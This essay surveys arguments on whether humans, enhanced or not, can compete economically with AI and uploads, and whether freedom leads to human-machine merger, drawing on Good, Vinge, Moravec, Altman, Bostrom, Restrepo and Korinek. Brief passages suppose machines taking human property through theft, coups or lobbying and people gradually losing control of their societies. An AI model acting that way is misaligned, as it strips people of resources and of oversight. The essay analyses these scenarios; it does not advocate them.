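# Could Enhanced Humans Compete with Artificial Minds, and Would Freedom Lead Humans to Merge with Machines?

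## The question and the kinds of mind it compares

Writers on artificial intelligence have argued since the 1960s about what would happen to people once machines, or other people who had changed their own brains, could out-think them. Two claims recur in this argument, and people often make them together.

One possibility is that people with unaltered brains would lose their competitive position. Firms would replace them with artificial minds or heavily augmented humans, and power would shift to whoever did the work. Sterri makes the economic part of this argument in *AI and the Transition Paradox*, claiming that most humans will not be able to compete with AI, so there will be little demand for ordinary people's labour.

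The other claim is that freedom would lead humans to merge with machines. On this view, free people will reject the controls needed to hold the technology back and will choose to join themselves to it. Human and machine development would then end in merged minds rather than two separate kinds, a tendency called convergence. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that limiting AI would require unprecedented state surveillance and coercion, so people will probably take the risk, and that keeping control of the world will then depend partly on an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

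Either claim could be true without the other. People could lose their position and never merge with machines, or they could merge for pleasure or health even if nobody was out-competing them. The claims are connected because fear of losing is one of the main reasons people give for merging, and that reason goes away if merging doesn't help them keep up.

### Four kinds of mind

- An *unaugmented human* is a person whose brain nobody has altered or joined to a device to raise its abilities. Ordinary tools don't disqualify anyone, and a laptop with a chatbot on it is an ordinary tool.
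- An *enhanced human* is a person whose mental abilities drugs, genes or implants have raised above the usual human range. A drug that brings a failing memory back to normal falls short of this.
- An *upload* is a computer emulation of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does.
- An *artificial mind* is a thinking system that people designed or trained and did not copy from a brain. Today's language models are the obvious case. The word "mind" implies nothing here about consciousness, since what counts in a competition is what the system can do.

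Uploads and artificial minds both run on computers, and "digital mind" covers the pair.

Nobody has uploaded a human brain, and enhanced humans in this strict sense do not yet exist, but artificial minds are already at work. The evaluation group METR rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time human testers need for the same work. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure. The models' judgment lags behind. Newsroom America also reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations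 and found none of the results useful.

### One research project, four researchers

Take a research project. Somebody has to pick a question, think about it, run whatever experiments it needs and write it up.

An artificial mind has already done the thinking part of one such project alone. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of three-part conditions. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a well-known hypothesis that the time needed to solve this problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. A person typing 40 words a minute, full time, would need roughly two years to type that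 much text.

Mathematics suits artificial minds because a computer can check a proof. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. The estimated length of tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate was 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. So an artificial mind that can settle a famous conjecture may still be a poor choice to run an ordinary, messy project from start to finish.

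An upload would begin at the speed of the person it came from and could then be sped up. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *The Universal Robot*, imagined a speed dial that goes from 1 to 10,000, where a friend's spoken sentence lasts for hours. Neither kind of biological human has such a dial, but an enhanced human might gain depth of thought, which is different from speed. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a merely faster human-level mind "weakly" superhuman and compared it to a dog's mind running at very high speed, which probably wouldn't reach one human insight even after a thousand years' worth of dog thoughts.

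Thinking faster also does not speed up a project by the same factor, since experiments need time and equipment of their own. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Write L for the labour and C for the computing power, and the rate at which researchers find better algorithms is

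$$\text{rate} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With C fixed, doubling the rate of research takes four times the labour. If this relation holds on Moravec's dial, which is far outside the range Cotra had in mind, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a rival at speed 1, with the same laboratory, would do research only about 100 times faster, which is still a large lead.

Cotra built the model to make sense of a real case. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain coming from AI itself. Labour is only one input, and easy ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster, so Cotra reckons that AI must be multiplying the researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic staff informally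 say twelve. Outsiders have to take part of this on trust because the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The four kinds of mind differ more in how easily they can be copied than in speed. A second human researcher, enhanced or not, takes twenty-odd years to raise and teach, even if doctors know how to repeat the enhancement. A trained model is a file, and an upload would be one too, so a laboratory that wants a hundred of either needs the hardware but no more teaching. Still, a hundred copies would get less done than one mind running a hundred times faster. Cotra's tenfold figure describes researchers who live ten days for every day that passes outside. Each would get more done than a team of ten, which loses time to coordination. Cotra doubts that any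 amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The minds also differ in upkeep. A human researcher needs food, sleep, a home and a salary whether or not the experiment is running, and an enhanced one has the added cost of the implant or drug. A digital mind needs chips and electricity, and its owner can switch it off between projects. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. A human brain, at about 20 watts, uses that much in a minute. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall toward the cost of electricity.

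Nobody knows how much an upload would cost to run, because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. Moravec scaled up from the retina and estimated ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain, which is modest by present standards. But Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If so, the computers of the day were as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. An upload might therefore be cheap or extremely expensive to run, and the detailed case for digital minds has to address this uncertainty.

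### From Good to Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument about machines in 1965, in passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Retellings often omit that condition, but Vinge includes it when he quotes the sentence.

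Good's reasoning establishes that the machine would be a better designer than any person, but not how much better each new machine would be. If each gain in design skill produced a smaller gain in the next machine, progress could level off. Good also thought the machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, but it didn't. His argument gives people no role after the first machine, except perhaps to keep control of it, and leaves out the possibility that they might improve too.

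Vinge's 1993 paper for a NASA symposium proposed that superhuman intelligence might emerge in computers, in networks together with their users, through interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or through biological improvements to the human brain. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and thought it very likely much easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, and building on that should be simpler than starting from nothing. So far, AI has advanced faster than any enhancement inside the skull. But Intelligence Amplification also included a person with a PhD using a good workstation, a combination Vinge thought could get full marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. In the terms above, that person is an unaugmented human with a tool.

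The paper also contains an earlier version of the claim about freedom, based on rivalry rather than liberty. Vinge argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else achieves it first. The best outcome he could describe was for humans to become their own successors and treat those who stayed as they were kindly. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building artificial minds, but he ended up unsure. A reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

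Moravec was more cheerful about humans being replaced. *The Universal Robot* forecasts machines that, from about 2050, could take over every essential task, including research and running companies, while humans live on a nature preserve funded by industry in space. Moravec called such machines the children of our minds. Passages from the 1988 book *Mind Children*, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, describe human culture passing directly from one generation of machines to the next and no longer depending on human biology.

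Anyone who found the preserve dull could follow the machines by having their mind surgically transferred to a computer. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of the patient's brain, writes a program that models it, and tunes the program until its signals match those of the living tissue. The surgeon then connects the program in place of that layer, removes the layer, and repeats the process on the next one. The patient stays conscious throughout. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer, where its speed can be adjusted.

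The inventor Ray Kurzweil made merging with machines his central forecast. Mal Warwick on Books traces the forecast to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, his 2024 book predicts that people will connect their brains to layers of "virtual neurons" in the cloud around 2045. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the date still stood. He denies that humans and computers compete. EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (2024) gives his position as "Computers aren't in competition with us. They're an extension of us." That would settle the question if all computing were connected to people, but nothing in the forecast stops a company from running the same virtual neurons without a person.

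### Altman's "The Merge"

Most people in the technology industry know the argument from Altman's short 2017 essay, *The Merge*. Altman argues that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all happen unless humanity destroys itself first, because scientific advances eventually come about if physics permits them. He expects two species to come into conflict if both want something only one can have, in this case to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". He thinks everyone would be better off on one team whose members care about each other's well-being, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humanity would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a bigger one and then has nothing left to do.

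Altman assumes that artificial minds would want dominance, but a system that people design need not want it. He also treats merging as a way to put humans and machines on one team, but a team needs shared aims. People can share aims without connecting their brains, and a connection would not by itself make a person or a machine care about the other. Even a perfect merge would leave open what happens when merged people meet artificial minds that never merged with anyone. Altman also says almost nothing about freedom. His evidence that the merge had already begun is that phones tell people what to do and feeds determine how they feel, which reads more like a loss of freedom than a use of it.

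That evidence also shows how loosely Altman uses the word "merge". It could mean plugging electrodes into our brains, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that people in intimate relationships with an AI have not merged with it, and this seems right. If friendship with a chatbot or a phone habit is enough, well over a billion people have already merged and there is nothing left to forecast. We also couldn't ask whether merging helps anyone compete, because the merged and the unmerged would be the same people.

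From here on, *merger* therefore has a narrower meaning, which is a lasting join between a person's brain and artificial computing that does part of that person's thinking. A chatbot on a screen doesn't count because nothing joins it to the brain. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor is joined to the brain, but it doesn't count either because it carries out decisions the brain has already made. Moravec's patient counts as merged halfway through the operation, when some layers of the mind are in the computer and the rest are still in the skull. The patient no longer counts at the end, having become an upload with no brain left to join. Kurzweil's virtual neurons would easily count.

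By this standard, Altman's more recent forecast is much milder than convergence. *The Gentle Singularity* still predicts a slow merge, but Altman now expects many people to go on living in much the same way while "at least some" decide to plug in.

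## What it means to be outcompeted

In Altman's milder forecast, some people plug in and the rest live much as they do now. Whether that would be bad for the rest depends on what they would lose. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) pointed out that one kind of mind can outcompete another in two senses. In the first, the winners gradually acquire the losers' resources until the losers have nothing left and die out, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. In the second, the losers carry on indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers, but their shares of the population and the wealth keep shrinking. Having less than before is an absolute loss, while having a smaller share of a larger total is a relative loss.

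The two can come far apart. Suppose humans own 99% of the world's wealth and it grows by 3% a year, while machines own the other 1% and theirs grows by 30%. The machines catch up after *t* years, where

$$99 \times 1.03^{t} = 1 \times 1.30^{t}$$

and *t* comes to a little under 20. By then human wealth has risen by about 80%. After 40 years humans own less than 1% of everything and are more than three times as rich as when they started.

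That is comfortable as long as people want things that the economy can make more of, but the supply of land is fixed. If land prices rise in line with total wealth, the amount of land humans could afford depends only on their share of that wealth, so it falls by about half in the first 20 years and by 99% within 40. A shrinking share of wealth can therefore leave people able to buy less of anything in fixed supply. Much of the disagreement about artificial minds and the economy is about how many of the things people need are like land, and who owns them.

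Bostrom thought a relative loss by "eudaemonic agents" would be a disaster even if they survived. These are minds that are conscious and value things like friendship, humour and art for their own sake. They lose to minds that have given all this up for efficiency. In one of his scenarios, uploads hire an outside module to do their arithmetic, then one to choose their words, then one to run their personal lives, until the economy is full of clever machinery but nobody is left to enjoy anything. Bostrom explicitly did not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines were conscious and their lives went well.

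Later in the same paper, he allows that property-owning robots that feel nothing could leave eudaemonic agents better off by adding to total wealth. This is consistent with the earlier claim if the comparison is with what would have happened without the robots. People lose if robots take sunlight and matter that people would have used, and they gain if robots create wealth that nobody else would have created, even though the human share shrinks in both cases.

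### Trade with a much better worker

Sterri's claim that there will be little demand for ordinary people's labour has a standard reply, which is comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other output to do it than anyone else does, and they can have one even if they are worse at every task. Take a machine and a human who can each write reports or make care visits:

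| | Reports per hour | Care visits per hour | Reports given up for each visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine is a thousand times better than the human at writing reports and a hundred times better at care. But in the time it takes to make one care visit, the machine could write ten reports, while the human could write only one. If the human takes over a visit and the machine writes reports instead, there are nine more reports to share.

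Suppose a report sells for $0.50. The human can earn $0.50 an hour from reports, so they won't make visits for less. The machine's owner gives up $5 worth of reports for each visit, so no customer needs to pay a human more than $5. The human therefore earns between $0.50 and $5 an hour, and trade continues however good the machine becomes.

This reasoning doesn't guarantee a wage above the cost of living. A human who works ten hours a day at the top rate earns $50. If food and rent cost $60 a day, the human can't live on that wage, even though both sides gain from the trade.

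The ceiling on the human's wage can also fall. At $0.50 a report, the machine brings in $500 an hour. If another machine like it costs only $50 an hour to build and run, firms will keep adding machines until a report sells for about $0.05, and then the most a human can earn is $0.50 an hour. Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, so this wage might buy more than $0.50 does today, though probably not more land.

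Comparative advantage also assumes that dealing with the human takes no machine time. In the example above, a human visit saves 36 seconds of machine time. If it takes 40 seconds of machine time to explain the job, check the work and cover the risk of mistakes, nobody hires the human at any wage. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by the economists Benzell and Fradkin, discusses a common comparison in which people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. Some argue that even then useful exchange would be possible, because the AI's time has other uses. But the difficulty of dealing with ants is roughly why people don't employ them, although there are surely jobs that ants could do.

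### Wages priced in compute

Economists have recently worked out where human wages would end up if machines could do everything. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do each kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing power (compute), including physical work through machines they control. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which the economy must keep expanding to keep growing, and supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy, food and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. In the long run machines take on all the bottleneck work, because human labour is limited and growth would otherwise stall. People can still work alongside them or keep some of the supplementary work for themselves.

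Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and sets their relative price. This explains the apparent conflict with the textbook version of comparative advantage, where each side specialises. With enough machines, some would make care visits as well as write reports, and a visit would cost exactly $5.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes

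$$Y = A\,(Q + cH)$$

Here *Q* is the total compute, *H* is the number of workers, *c* is the compute it would take to replace one worker, and *A* is the output from one more unit of compute. Adding a worker is the same as adding *c* units of compute, so the wage is *A* times *c*. The $5 visit is an example, since 36 seconds of a machine that earns $500 an hour is worth $5. Supplementary work that humans still do pays less than *A* times *c*, because firms would automate it if it paid more.

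Labour's share of income is then

$$\frac{cH}{Q + cH}$$

which goes to zero as *Q* grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that all the world's computers could together perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. Even on the low figure, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If replacing a worker took as much compute as a brain, the world's computing power would have to grow about 8,000-fold before labour's share fell to half. It might take far less, since few jobs use everything a brain can do. Restrepo also cites an estimate that the total could one day reach 10<sup>54</sup>, and at that point the share is zero for all practical purposes.

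A share of zero is compatible with a good wage. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before the machines came. If 1% of the workforce, with a representative mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, their pay outside the zone equals the output the economy would lose if they left. If this were less than they could produce in the zone, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient. So they must earn at least their old wages where they are.

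The proof covers total pay, not each person's pay. Restrepo shows that wages move in jumps when automation is limited by what machines can do rather than by how much compute there is. A specialist's pay drops suddenly when a machine takes over their last protected task. The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land and energy too, and Restrepo concedes that it would have to compete for them with everyone outside. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but this doesn't guarantee a gain for people who own no land.

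Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares a world with no automation to one with full automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and automating the rest could make workers worse off. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. Materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth no matter what machines can do. And the owners of AI companies might become powerful enough that workers are paid less than their work is worth, in which case Restrepo's wage formula would no longer apply.

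They also question whether compute can replace everything. An athlete's work is valuable because a human does it, so no amount of compute can replace it. For this kind of work *c* is infinite and the ceiling on wages disappears. Pay would then depend on how many customers insist on a human, how much money they have, and how many displaced workers try to enter the same trade, many of whom could fail.

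The reply's argument about timing has aged badly. Thompson and colleagues thought some abilities might need enormous increases in compute. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI score by August 2025 was 16%, against a human average of 62%. Models have since scored well above that average. Their point that a machine may be able to do a job and still cost more than the person who does it now doesn't depend on the test.

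### The return of Malthus

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make a gloomier forecast, centred on land and energy, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017; published as a book chapter in 2019). Most of the paper is about taxes, wages and unemployment, but the closing section, which they call speculative, describes two scenarios for what happens if superhuman intelligence arrives.

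In the first scenario, people enhance themselves. Humans currently differ little in intelligence compared with the gap between us and the next most intelligent species. If people could buy more intelligence, the richest might become orders of magnitude more productive than everyone else. They would have a strong reason to keep buying, since other rich people might otherwise overtake them. Everyone else would have only technology old enough to be in the public domain, and would fall further behind as the technology improved faster. Korinek and Stiglitz compare this with healthcare, where some countries treat access as a right and others leave more of it to the market. Life expectancy in the richest countries is already two thirds longer than in the least developed.

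In the other scenario, artificial minds develop separately from people and pursue their own goals. Korinek and Stiglitz expect this to differ from enhancement only in the short run, because once the richest enhanced humans are far enough ahead, everyone else can treat them as a separate species of artificial agent. An unaugmented person who is outbid for a home is in much the same position whether the higher bidder is an enhanced human or a machine.

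The equivalence is economic. Enhanced people would still have unenhanced parents and cousins, and would vote in the same elections, so they might treat unenhanced people better than a separate species would. The gap also lasts only while the technology keeps improving quickly, because versions in the public domain would catch up if progress slowed.

What follows in either case depends on an old idea. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until food runs short, so that any gain in output ends up feeding more people at the same low standard of living. Korinek and Stiglitz think this described most of human history fairly well. Rich countries escaped because output grew faster than population and people chose to have fewer children. Artificial minds need not be so restrained, and the cost of making another one keeps falling, while the cost of raising a child does not. (Copied uploads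 could drive down one another's wages in the same way.)

The early stages of being outcompeted would be pleasant, because people would gain from trading with artificial minds, which would mostly want things like silicon that people have little use for. As the artificial minds grew in number, they would bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people could no longer afford them. The human population could shrink without anyone starving if people decided against having children because of the price of space and schooling.

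People could avoid this in two ways. First, the scarce resources could stop being scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people use only about 0.1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and that there is more beyond the Earth. Second, people could own the machines, which the scenario assumes they do not or cannot do. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that people could keep ownership of machines far more intelligent than they are, because a two-year-old can't enforce property rights against adults. But two-year-olds do own property, through trustees, wherever adults uphold the law. People might keep their property in the same way if they had artificial minds they could trust to act for them.

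### A model that treats humans and machines alike

Korinek (2018) puts this argument into mathematics in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*. In his model, humans and machines both absorb resources to maintain and multiply themselves, and both supply labour, whereas economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he says that "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but that the economic function is the same.

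In the simplest version there is one good and a fixed amount of land, *T*. Output is

$$Y = T^{\alpha}\,(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^{1-\alpha}$$

where *L* is the number of humans (*h*) or machines (*m*), *A* is how much work each one does, and *α* measures how much land matters. Each type also has an upkeep, *s*, the amount of the good that keeps its numbers steady. Machines then benefit humans if

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_m}{s_m} > \frac{A_h}{s_h}$$

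which means that machines must do enough more work per unit of upkeep than humans do.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that *α* is one third and that the land on its own supports a billion people. With that many people, the land is crowded, and one more worker adds only two thirds of what a person needs to live on. People get by because they also collect the rent on the land. A machine collects no rent, so it covers its upkeep only if it does more than 1.5 times as much work per unit of upkeep as a person. Below that level, machines take resources from people.

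Now suppose machines do three times as much work per unit of upkeep. The same land can support two billion people, or one billion who each live about 67% better, so people are clearly better off with the machines. But the wage has halved and now covers only a third of what a person needs. People rely on rent for the rest, and none of them could survive on a job alone.

This assumes that humans own the land. If the machines owned it, people would have only their wages to live on, and they would die out. The economy would carry on without them, since machines would buy what machines produced. Korinek rejects the idea that an economy needs human customers. Korinek's later slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, add that machines wouldn't need to be conscious to take part.

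Korinek finds that, as machines keep improving, human wages and population both fall toward zero unless humans keep all the property, machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into human goods, or human labour is essential to something machines need. The second condition fails because machines already use land and electricity, which people need too. The third fails under Restrepo's assumption that compute can do any work. Only the first, human ownership of all property, could then prevent the fall.

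### Living on property

People who own enough capital don't need a wage. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes forecasts of economic ruin on these grounds, arguing that even when human labour is worth nothing, humans will by default still own capital that brings in a significant income.

The objection also exposes a weak point in the example of the 3% and the 30%, which gave no reason why human wealth should grow so slowly. If people can buy shares in the companies that own the machines, they can earn 30% as well. If they then spend a tenth of their wealth at the end of every year while the machines spend nothing, the machines still catch up, but it takes about 44 years. By then humans are more than 900 times richer than they were at the start.

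"Humans" here means people who own shares, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself says that only a small fraction of people would own the capital. Someone who has lived on wages and has no savings gets nothing from a 30% return, and may not have the chance to start saving once the wages stop. These people could become poorer in absolute terms even as humanity as a whole grows richer.

People who own property might also lose it. Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to be tempted to sell their land, because artificial minds may be more patient and able to earn more from it, and so willing to pay more. Korinek has proposed rules to prevent this. Bostrom worried about theft, whether openly through a coup or quietly through lobbying for unfair laws, and expected resources to flow on balance toward the more productive side. But he thought a conflict would probably not set all humans against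 all machines, and some people might ally themselves with the winners and keep their property permanently.

Losing property would also matter more than it does now. A person who loses their savings today can support themselves by working. If wages no longer covered the cost of living, they couldn't, and people would depend on the courts and the government to protect what they own.

### Keeping a say

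Governments might stop doing that. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any machine trying to seize it. In the conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they attribute this mainly to machines becoming more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, but together they leave people with little influence.

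Politics shows how this could work. A government that relies on its people for taxes, soldiers and civil servants has good reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it can tax machines, defend itself with them and staff its offices with them, those reasons go away. Elections might continue, but strikes and tax revolts would no longer threaten the government, and officials who depended on AI for advice might approve decisions they could not judge for themselves. People could even be rich, but they would have no power to defend their income.

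A commenter on the forum LessWrong found the economic argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* hard to believe. Most shareholders know little about what their companies do, the commenter argued, yet the companies still work largely in their interest. Companies run by AI could do the same, with most of the surplus going to the owners. The commenter suspected that this would concentrate power in a few human hands rather than take it from humans in general. That seems a fair description of the near term, though the two outcomes would differ little for an unaugmented person who owns no shares.

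Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these forecasts hardly ever fight back. Every feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe makes the problem worse, so in their account society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks history makes this unlikely. People respond to what they believe is coming, and even mistaken beliefs can have large effects, as when a false rumour that a bank is bankrupt starts a run that ruins it. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore set off a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before the AI arrives.

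The history of monarchy gives some support to Jedlička, who expects upheaval. Britain still governs in the name of a king who has almost no say, but it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution to reduce the crown to that role. Resistance doesn't guarantee a good result for those who resist, and its timing matters. Workers can stop an economy only while the economy needs them. If the upheaval comes early, people would enter it with most of their bargaining power intact. If it comes after machines have taken over the bottlenecks, people would be left with their votes, their property and whatever goodwill the machines' owners still felt toward them.

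## Where digital minds gain a computational advantage

How soon machines could take over the bottlenecks depends largely on how much more useful thinking they can do than people in the same time or for the same money. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) listed reasons to expect a large computational advantage, from faster hardware to the ability to copy a trained worker. No artificial mind could do a job at the time, so Sotala reasoned from how brains and computers work. Some of these advantages now appear in working systems, while others have turned out to be smaller or harder to use than expected.

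### Thinking faster

Serial speed is how quickly a mind completes steps that it has to take one after another. Sotala notes that a mind running just 10% faster gains more than an extra month of thinking every year.

The parts of a computer are far more than 10% faster than the parts of a brain. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which covers much of the same ground as Sotala's survey, adds some figures. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, and light in a glass fibre travels at about 200 million. In a hundredth of a second, a signal can cross about a metre of nerve or 2,000 kilometres of glass. The skull limits the size of a brain, but a digital mind could fill a warehouse and still work as one system because its signals travel so quickly.

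METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes today's AI agents as typically "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete, not ten million times faster. They are faster partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. Some of the best models are slow. O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on a set of benchmark tests and cost $26.54 per task, or about $35 per hour of running time. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using some 86 billion of them at once, while chips have to work through billions of stored numbers for every word a model writes.

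### Why a thousand processors aren't a thousand times faster

Computers now improve mostly by doing more things at once rather than by doing each step faster. In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what this can achieve. If a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel and the rest can't, then *n* processors speed up the task by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

Suppose that 95% of a task can run in parallel and there are 1,000 processors. Then

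$$S = \frac{1}{0.05 + 0.00095} \approx 20$$

If 95% of a task's running time comes from work that can be split among processors, adding enough of them reduces that part to almost no time. The other 5% takes as long as before, so even a million processors could not make the task more than 20 times faster.

The same limit helps explain why a hundred copies of a researcher would get less done than one running a hundred times faster. If the copies can divide only 80% of a project among themselves, they finish it about five times as fast as one researcher would. But if half the project's time goes to experiments that can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking only halves the total time.

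This is much more pessimistic than Cotra's square-root model, in which a thousand times as much research labour makes progress about 32 times faster. Cotra's model has no ceiling because it assumes that extra thought can partly substitute for experiments, while Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work in each part of the job is fixed. Which assumption fits better probably depends on the field. Programmers can often avoid a test run by planning better, but researchers studying ageing in mice still have to wait for the mice to age.

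Extra processors also let people take on bigger problems, as a commenter on a draft of Sotala's paper explained in the discussion of *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*. With a kilobyte of data, a partly parallel program soon runs out of work to divide, so 1,000 processors do no better than two or three. With a petabyte, a trillion times as much data, it can keep all 1,000 busy. If the steps that can't run in parallel take up 5% of an hour on 1,000 processors, a single processor would need 950 hours to do the same work.

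A digital mind with more parallel hardware might take as long as a person to reach an answer but consider far more possibilities. Sotala compares this to having a larger working memory, and notes that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence in rats, in humans and across species. Human organisations can also gain parallel power, though not serial speed, by hiring more people, but they become less efficient as they grow.

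### The brain against the chip

The number of operations a brain performs each second is much less certain than the speed of its signals. The most careful estimate is probably still Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of its methods starts with the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses (the connections between neurons), assumes that each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, and allows 1 to 100 operations per signal. Multiplying these gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to match what a brain can do, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%.

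Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and uses about 700 watts, against the brain's 20.

| If a brain's work takes | H100 chips to match it | Power they use |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second | a hundredth of one | 7 watts |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 700 watts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 million | 700 megawatts |

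By Carlsmith's middle estimate, the brain is about 35 times more energy-efficient than an H100 chip, and by his highest, 35 million times. This efficiency also reduces the energy needed for learning. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. An H100 uses that much in seven months, and companies train large models on tens of thousands of chips.

The brain's energy efficiency protects human workers less than these ratios suggest. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100 costs seven cents an hour, so an employer would save little by using a brain to do the same work on less power. The chip costs more than its electricity, but many copies of a model can share the cost of one training run. If a brain's work takes 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, the electricity costs $7 an hour and the machine's advantage shrinks. At 10<sup>21</sup>, it costs $70,000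 an hour, and no machine could compete with a person by matching the brain operation for operation.

Later research on single neurons points toward the higher figures. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) found that reproducing the behaviour of one detailed model neuron took an artificial network five to eight layers deep. This matters most for uploads, which have to copy what neurons do. Sotala points out that the designers of an artificial mind can use any method that works, so such a mind might need much less computing than an upload. The successes of artificial minds in mathematics show that a machine can do some of a brain's hardest work without imitating its neurons, though they don't reveal how much computing a brain does.

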